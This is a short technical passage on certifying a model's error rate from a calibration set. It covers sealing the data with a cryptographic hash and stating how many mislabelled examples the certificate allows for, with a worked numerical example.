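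Sealing the calibration set prevents people from adjusting labels after they have seen the results. Before running the model, the developer fixes the examples, the labels and the rule for computing the certificate, and stores a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The developer can still make corrections later, but only with a written reason and under a rule that does not depend on whether the model was right. This would rule out rechecking only the recorded failures, which makes a certificate too lenient. Sealing does not protect against mistakes or attacks that happened before it.

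Every certificate should also state the ε or m that it allows for and the evidence behind that number. For a system with 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, the statement might read: "Average error rate of at most 10%, provided that no more than nine calibration labels are wrong. Blind checks of 258 randomly chosen labels found no mistakes, which supports this limit at 95% confidence." To allow for the nine wrong labels, the threshold would be at rank 910 instead of 901. A regulator who doubts the limit of nine can ask for more checks, or calculate the error rate that the certificate would guarantee if 20 labels were wrong.
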